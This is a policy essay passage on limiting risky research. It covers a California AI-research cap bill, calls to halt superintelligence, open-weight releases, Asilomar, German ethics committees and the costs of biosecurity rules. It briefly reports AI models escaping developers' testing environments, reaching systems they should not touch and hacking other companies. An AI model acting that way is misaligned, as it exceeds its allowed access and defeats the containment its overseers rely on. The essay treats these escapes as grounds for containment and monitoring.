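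A California bill, SB 27, shows what a limit on inputs might look like. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026, and *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains its two mechanisms. The first would cap the share of a developer's computing power that it may use for frontier research. For a set period after a developer last changes a model's weights, the second would bar the developer from using the model to automate frontier research, though it could still train and test the model, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security. Both would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model.

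If the cap were 50%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 50,000 of them for research. It could double its research by buying another 100,000 chips, as long as it found customers for the other half or left them idle. The cap would therefore slow a company's research without stopping it. The bill also wouldn't forbid any topic, and almost no university could spend enough to be covered. Lifland and colleagues, who are not neutral because they have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, hope it will meaningfully slow AI development and say openly that its purpose is to slow research. A judge should therefore not treat the bill as a rule about electricity or chips that happens to affect science.

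### Dangers before release

Regulators usually let people invent a risky technology and control how they sell it. Supporters of earlier intervention have two main reasons for thinking this won't work for AI.

The first is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026, Hashim and colleagues described a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development of new models, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. They wrote that this evidence had strengthened the belief that companies were close to recursive self-improvement, when AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. By some estimates, they added, recursive self-improvement could happen as early as the summer of 2027.

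Faster research can be good, for example when it produces a cure in half the time. The worry is that methods for controlling AI models, and the institutions that supervise them, won't speed up to match. For example, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If AI doubled the speed of research, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.

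Outsiders can't easily check how fast this is happening, because the companies do the research internally. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could help without restricting anyone's research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop later models. The results would make it much easier to judge whether a limit on research is needed.

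The second reason is that a model can do damage before its release. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Congresswoman Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Jacobs complained in November about models that escape from tests and hack other companies. Because of this risk, a coalition letter to the Senate, published by ARI in September, asked for more examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before release.

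These incidents are a stronger reason for intervening early than recursive self-improvement, because they have already happened and recursive self-improvement is still a forecast. They also make a frontier laboratory look more like a virology laboratory, where the state may insist on containment whatever the scientists hope to learn. But they mostly support containment measures, such as secure test environments, outside inspectors and a duty to report escapes. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, considered independent monitors inside AI companies among the most promising ideas. Incidents like these would justify limiting capabilities only if containment kept failing or nobody knew how to contain the next model.

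### Calls to halt work on superintelligence

Some people want to stop the research before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the statement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

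More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, have asked for something less drastic. In July 2026 they signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, may build AI above a specified level of capability.

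The objections to a halt are of very uneven quality.

One objection to halting AI research is that it would concentrate power. A government that enforced the halt by inspecting every large computing centre, but exempted its own military, could end up as the only owner of the most capable systems. This is a good argument against such an exemption, but a less persuasive one against a halt that applies to everyone, because without a halt the same power may go to two or three companies.

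Another argument against restricting AI research is that people would lose its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he started out as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases and moved into AI because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed that up. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to. That is a reason to prefer conditions to a ban, although Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company, and so has a commercial interest in avoiding a ban.

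A delay in AI research might set medicine back less than it seems. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), points out that a promising molecule can still need a decade of clinical trials, and that recruiting patients often holds up the trials. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to speed up fields where a computer can check the results more than fields that need physical experiments. AI research is largely a field of the first kind, so a slowdown might delay new AI by years and new drugs by rather less. Narrower systems such as AlphaFold could also keep helping biologists in the meantime. But a permanent ban would give up every benefit that only superintelligence could bring, and nobody knows how large those benefits are.

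President Trump made the best-known version of the objection about rivals in September 2026, when he responded to calls for a slowdown from the heads of the major AI companies. In a post quoted by Hashim and colleagues, he wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models on the output of American models and could steal American methods. That is plausible for a rival that depends on copying, but less so for one with good researchers and plenty of chips. The reply also leaves out what happens when the rival catches up.

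How much rivals matter depends on which danger a halt in AI research is meant to prevent. A halt in one country could make things worse if the danger is that a hostile government will have superintelligence first. But if the danger is that no one can control such a system, building it first gives no protection, and one laboratory's recklessness is no less dangerous because another laboratory is reckless too.

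For freedom of science, the most important objection is that safety research needs capable models. Some faults may appear only in advanced systems, so researchers who can't build such systems can't study those faults. The Future of Life Institute's condition has a related weakness. If scientists are not allowed to do the work that would show whether superintelligence can be safe, they may never reach a consensus, which would make the prohibition permanent.

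Researchers could still do a great deal with existing models. Companies already have models that escape from tests, and nobody fully understands why. To keep this work going, SB 27 lets developers test new models and run them for safety and security, but forbids using them to automate frontier research. These uses are hard to tell apart, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better research assistant.

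Nobody has a good definition of the AI research to be halted. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a blunder because countries might have to resume later from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that "no one knows what that means". A criminal ban on superintelligence would be vaguer than the ban on possessing smallpox, because a virologist can identify a smallpox sample but an engineer can't tell in advance whether the next training run will produce superintelligence. Legislators could define the ban by computing power instead, but this would forbid some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones that need little computing power.

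A permanent ban would be very hard to justify under the necessity test, since it would stay in force even if scientists learned how to build the systems safely. A temporary limit on the largest training runs, set to expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, has a much better chance of passing. Justifying it would require evidence that containment isn't working, and so far that evidence is suggestive but thin.

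### Open weights

The restrictions so far apply only to a few rich companies that could afford to comply. A ban on releasing open weights would affect everyone who uses them, and it would also stop developers from publishing part of their work.

Whether model weights are speech is unsettled. The appeals courts that considered encryption software in the 1990s and in 2000 called source code speech because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights that way. They are billions of numbers produced by a training process rather than chosen by a person, and most people who download them only want to run the model. But no one composed the numbers in a table of telescope measurements either, and a government that banned its publication would surely be restricting speech. Weights also give information to researchers, who study them to find out how a model works.

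The nearest legal comparison may be a file for printing a gun, which people can also use to do something dangerous without understanding it. The company Defense Distributed sued after the State Department made it take such files off the internet. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one against letting the company repost them during the case, judging that the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary loss of a constitutional right. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

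Intermediate scrutiny is the best test for restrictions on releasing model weights, for the same reason that it suits a licence to train on viral genomes. A ban on all open release would fail that test, because most open models are harmless. A rule that covered only models with a demonstrated ability to help cause mass deaths would have a good chance of surviving. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be vulnerable if it applied to open weights without firm deadlines and a right of appeal, because it would then resemble the licensing system that Daniel Bernstein defeated.

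The EU has so far encouraged open release. The AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Outside researchers would lose a lot if governments barred developers from releasing model weights. With the weights, they can look inside a model, retrain it, and repeat a test years later on the same system. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer doesn't learn what they are looking for. A researcher who only has access through a website depends on a company that can change the model at any time, forbid certain tests in its terms of service, or close the account.

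FAS, an American science-policy organisation, has argued that without independent research nobody knows whether the AI systems now in use are safe, and that companies don't test them adequately after launch. It wants Congress to create a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith. This would help with tests that anyone can do from outside, but it wouldn't let anyone examine the weights. To allow that, a government could require developers to admit qualified researchers to a secure computing environment, like the one proposed for pathogen data. The researchers would still need approval, and a company might be slow to admit its critics.

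The case for restricting the open release of AI models is that release is permanent and users can remove a model's safeguards. But the danger depends on how much the new model adds to what is already available. If people can freely download equally capable models from a developer abroad, an American ban deprives American researchers of a tool and does little to stop criminals. Release could matter a great deal, though, if the new model is far more capable than every other open one.

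That suggests delaying the open release of the most capable models instead of banning it. A developer could first offer a model through a supervised service, then publish the weights once testing and experience gave no reason to fear a catastrophe. Most scientists could tolerate a delay of a few months. A longer delay would do more damage the faster AI improves, because outside safety researchers would be studying models that no longer resembled the ones the companies were using.

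## Who should decide, and what restrictions cost research

If a developer withholds a model's weights until testing gives no reason to fear a catastrophe, someone has to judge when that condition is met. Someone also has to judge whether a virologist's experiment is too dangerous to fund, or her paper too dangerous to publish. It is hard to find a judge who is both well informed and disinterested, because the people who know the most about a piece of research usually have the most to gain from it.

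### Researchers, colleagues, committees and governments

| Who decides | What they know | What they want | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | The project in detail, but often little about misuse | Results, credit and the next grant | An employer and a funder |
| The scientific community | The field, including what others can already do | Progress, and freedom from outside control | Mainly one another |
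| An independent body | Several subjects, but less about each project | A sound decision, and no blame for a disaster | Whoever appointed it, and sometimes a court |
| The state | Secret intelligence and public priorities, but less science | Public safety, but also votes and military advantage | Voters and courts |

A researcher can act fastest because she is the first to know if a virus starts to behave unexpectedly. But she may have spent years on the project, which can make it hard to judge impartially, and she is unlikely to be an expert on how criminals think. If every researcher decides alone, the most optimistic laboratory can go ahead with work that all the others have judged too dangerous.

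Colleagues can correct some of that optimism because they know how much is already public, but they are less good at judging misuse. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article on dual-use research, warns that journal editors may be unable to assess biosecurity risks, and that nobody can really control the spread of a finished manuscript. Colleagues also share an interest in avoiding outside oversight. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) observe in *Antipodal Biosecurity* that scientists, like most special interest groups, prefer self-regulation. Smith and Kamradt-Scott think self-regulation may be practical for publications, but they want independent review of government-funded research.

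An independent body can include people with no stake in the project. Smith and Kamradt-Scott want its members to understand politics and society as well as biology. The review body that the US government announced in July 2026 has some of that breadth of expertise, but it advises the agencies that fund the research. Members of an independent body can still fear blame, which may make them too cautious.

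Only a state can enforce restrictions on people who don't want to cooperate, including companies that take no public money. But a state can also have the worst motives. Governments ran the largest biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century, and a code-breaking agency that decides which cryptography research may go ahead has an obvious interest in blocking work that would make codes harder to break.

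There is hardly a scientific community to consult about an unreleased frontier model. The company developing it employs the researchers, pays for the work and keeps the results, so researchers elsewhere can't correct its judgement.

### The pause before Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, said at a summer course that she planned to join DNA from different organisms. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, recounts how much her plan alarmed other scientists. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such "recombinant" DNA as they multiplied.

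In 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments until they could meet to discuss them. The technique used in those experiments had not harmed anybody, and the direct danger seemed remote. Berg admitted that the pause might mean giving up some worthwhile experiments. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that scientists kept to the pause, as far as anyone can know.

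The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After three days the participants agreed that scientists could resume most of the work, using safer host organisms and containment matched to the estimated risk. They recommended deferring some experiments, including those with DNA from dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm did not occur. The voluntary pause had lasted only about seven months, and rules that the NIH could enforce through its grants soon replaced it.

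About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a few lawyers and one bioethicist. The journalists present had to hold their reports until the meeting ended. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter regulation by acting first, and quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means".

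The omission of warfare looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. No agreement on laboratory containment could have stopped that programme, but discussing weapons at Asilomar probably would not have stopped it either, since the Soviet government continued it even after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference.

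There was also a financial interest, as Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause. The patent eventually earned about $250 million, according to Asimov. This doesn't show that anyone at the meeting acted in bad faith, but a panel made up almost entirely of people in the field could not be neutral about its future.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to study the matter. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the research continue with a few safeguards beyond the NIH's. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the common assumption that lay people will ban research that frightens them.

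Berg came to doubt that Asilomar could work as well again. In a passage reproduced by Asimov, he explained that the scientists had acted before an entrenched opposition formed, whereas newer disputes are often "entwined with economic self-interest". Disputes over AI fit that description. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, which produced 23 principles but no pause. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to include a separate statement on the social consequences of their work, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. The employees of AI companies who signed Pacing the Frontier in 2026 asked the US government for help instead of announcing a pause of their own. Their choice was probably realistic, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to its competitors.

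### Germany's committees

After the bird flu dispute, the German government asked the country's Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, whether existing laws and codes did enough to prevent the misuse of research. The German Ethics Council (2014) concluded that they did not. It called for better training, a national code of conduct and international efforts to develop similar codes. It also wanted legislation to define dual-use research of concern, set up a central commission, and require scientists to consult it before starting such work. Funding would depend on the commission's approval. Some members wanted a federal agency to have the power to refuse permission.

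In June 2014, a month after the Council's report, Germany's main public research funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, published a rival plan that relied on self-regulation. Research institutions would set up local ethics committees, and a joint DFG-Leopoldina committee would support and monitor them.

The Council's call for a federal law failed. KPMG Law's *Dual Use* (2019) reports that the Greens proposed a motion in 2015 to carry out the recommendations, but the governing CDU/CSU and SPD rejected it. The states have gone a little further. By late 2024, eight of the sixteen had university laws urging institutions to consider the consequences of their research, and four of those laws called for ethics committees to take part.

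The latest detailed figures come from the joint committee's fifth report, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024). At least 122 committees or similar bodies advise more than 300 institutions. Between 2016 and 2023 they considered at least 124 cases and advised completely against nine, or about 7%.

In 2022 and 2023, 11 committees considered at least 30 projects. They cleared at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised against two outright. Some conditions were substantial. One committee asked scientists to consult it again before publishing any risky results on potential pandemic pathogens, and another recommended stricter containment than the state authority required. Of the two projects that committees opposed, one was a weapons collaboration in energy research and the other had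 partners known to work for the Chinese military.

These figures are minimums, because only 72 of the 142 contact people answered the survey, and their institutions had 59 of the committees. On average, the contact people guessed that their committees' visibility within their own institutions was below 50%. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that German research is mostly harmless, that the committees are lenient, or that the most worrying projects never reach them. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of serious concern remains rare.

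AI has been a small part of the committees' work so far. Only two of the 30 projects came from computer science, although half had no recorded field. Some members of the joint committee also tested their guidance by rehearsing a review of the drug-discovery model that had listed toxic molecules. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for the committees with a model statute from December 2025, warns that combining AI with fields such as biotechnology can shorten the time from basic research to application. But the committees mainly serve universities and research institutes, so they would not normally review a company's training of a frontier model.

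The guide rejects general "red lines", favours judging each case individually, and leaves final responsibility with the lead scientist. This protects scientific freedom, but it lets the person with the strongest interest in going ahead make the final decision. Salloch argued in 2018 that professional self-governance is inadequate for preserving biosecurity. The system also depends on local expertise, and DFG and Leopoldina acknowledge that not every committee has the knowledge of foreign countries and security policy that it may now need.

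Self-regulation can also restrict scientists. In its full opinion, the German Ethics Council pointed out that private organisations such as the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading institutes, have no power to make law. But an employer can enforce a code of conduct through employment law, and a court may treat a breach of the code as negligence. A scientist could therefore have to abandon a project because of a rule that no parliament voted on.

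The Council's plan would hardly have hindered researchers. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, published an article defending the plan on the ground that only about ten German projects a year would be of serious concern. The local committees take a week to three months to give an opinion. If a central commission were as quick, a legal duty to consult it about ten projects a year would be a small burden, and much milder than a ban. The duty would also reach scientists who have never heard of their local committee, if they recognised the danger in their own work.

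### Five objections to using law

In 2009 Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Lynda Pope argued that legislatures should forbid research only in extreme cases. They preferred codes of conduct, voluntary standards and limits on publication. They had five objections to using law:

1. Scientists can take forbidden research to another country.
2. Legislators describe fast-moving science badly.
3. Nobody can predict what a line of research will produce.
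4. Laws are hard to change once they are out of date.
5. Politicians give in to partisan pressure and passing alarm.

The first objection proved partly right, because some American stem-cell research depended on foreign partners after 2001. But many countries have banned cloning babies, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, even though attempts at a binding UN ban failed.

Marchant and Pope also thought that scientists might respect professional norms more than laws, because a bad reputation follows a person across borders. The case of He Jiankui counts against this. In 2018 he announced in China that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies, three years after an international summit of scientists had called such a step irresponsible. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Neither the threat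 of disapproval nor existing Chinese rules had stopped him, so the case is evidence that professional norms are weak but gives less support to the idea that laws work better.

Legislators have sometimes drafted research restrictions badly. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, legislators in several American states proposed bans that seemed to cover identical twins but not the technique that had produced Dolly. A California county's ordinance defined DNA as a protein. Specialists make mistakes too. The US law against possessing smallpox is clear about smallpox itself, but its definition worried scientists who worked on related viruses until the Justice Department advised in 2008 that it did not cover those viruses. Officials' July 2026 policy on dangerous research gives two different deadlines for the same guidance. The risk of vague wording is a good reason to keep criminal bans narrow.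 Vague wording does less damage in a code, where it usually leads to an unnecessary meeting at worst.

Marchant and Pope illustrate the unpredictability of research with insulin, which came out of research on digestion. But an ethical limit can also lead to useful research. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka reported a way to make adult mouse cells behave much like embryonic ones, partly because he wanted to avoid using embryos, though he relied on what others had learned from embryonic cells. Unpredictability is also a poor objection to law in particular, since committees and scientists can't predict where research will lead either. Marchant and Pope accept that well-meant research can produce unexpected dangers as well as cures.

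Their example of an outdated law is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the dose. Scientists soon realised that this was impractical, but Congress took until 1996 to fix it. American virologists have since had the opposite problem, because the government changed its approach to risky pathogen research in 2014, 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026, each time without legislation. For more than a year, scientists could not tell which rules applied. A statute with an expiry date might have served them better. Legislatures can also amend laws quickly, as the EU did with its AI Act two years after adopting it.

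The objection about politics has held up best. Marchant and Pope describe how members of Congress attacked NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, using a list that a conservative lobby group had compiled. In 2025 a senior NIH official overruled staff who had judged some projects harmless. But that happened without legislation, so avoiding legislation doesn't keep politics out. An official acting alone may be easier to pressure than a parliament that has to debate in public.

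### What the measured costs are

After the attacks of 2001, the US Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens, requiring the laboratories to register and their staff to undergo background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010), the first careful study of these rules, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a control. It found that the effects were more complicated than scientists had feared.

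Research on both pathogens grew, as more people published, more newcomers joined and more institutions worked together. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. American scientists wrote fewer papers with foreign scientists on anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria, even though that work was much less dangerous. The largest change was that each published paper took roughly two to five times as much research money as before.

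The rules alone don't explain that increase. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding at the same time, and some of the money went to buildings and drug development, which produce few papers. New grants also take years to yield results. The extra funding makes it hard to know how much the field would have grown without the rules. The study is therefore good evidence that a field can grow under strict rules when the government funds it generously, but it can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the extra funding.

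Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, had a better way to estimate what would have happened without the funding limits. They followed papers that cited important early work on human embryonic stem cells, and compared the American share with research abroad and in other fields. After President Bush limited federal funding in August 2001, American output fell 35% to 40% below the level they expected. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery depended on scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators.

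The funding limit therefore delayed American research more than it stopped it, and it affected some scientists more than others. A scientist at a rich university could find private money or a partner overseas, while one at a small college might have had to change subjects. If the aim had been to prevent a dangerous discovery, this recovery would have been a bad result, because much of the research eventually happened anyway.

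Restrictions can also change research without stopping any grants. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 scientists whose NIH grants members of Congress had attacked, and interviewed 30. Although NIH had defended the grants, about half of those surveyed said they now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. These are self-reports with no comparison group, and scientists who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. They still suggest that flagging awards for possible suspension, as NIH did in 2025, could affect research even where funding continues.

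Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for the 2014 funding pause or the 2025 suspensions. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the 2014 pause had stopped 21 projects, and that NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. These counts, like the count of 40 projects still on hold in 2026, measure how many teams lost time, but not what they would have found. Researchers could learn more by comparing the suspended tuberculosis projects with similar ones that continued, though the results will take several years to appear in journals. The rules on frontier AI are too new for this kind of study, which would also capture little of the work at companies that don't publish.

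### Disasters that did not happen

None of these studies can show whether a restriction was worth the research lost, mainly because no one can observe a disaster that a rule prevented. They also measure research by counting papers, though a thousand routine papers may matter less than one that leads to a vaccine, and they can't count experiments that nobody proposed. The stem-cell study provides no evidence about safety because the limits it examined were never meant to prevent an epidemic.

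Suppose a type of research has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and a rule would halve that chance. The rule would save an expected 5,000 lives a year. But the chance of twenty years without such a pandemic is about 98% without the rule and 99% with it, so a government that saw no pandemic in that time would have almost no evidence of whether the rule worked.

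The costs of restricting research are easier to document than the benefits. Scientists can point to a cancelled grant, a lost collaborator or a delayed drug, whereas a regulator who prevented a pandemic has no such evidence. The uncertainty doesn't automatically favour restriction, though, since a useless rule would leave the same lack of evidence as an excellent one.

Smaller accidents are easier to study because they are far more common than outbreaks, and American laboratories that hold the listed pathogens have to report releases and exposures. To test whether a new containment rule reduces accidents, a government could introduce it at some laboratories before others and compare their reports. This would work only if the government didn't punish honest reporting so heavily that people stopped reporting. Misuse can't be measured this way, because there are no reports from people who abandon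 plans for an attack.
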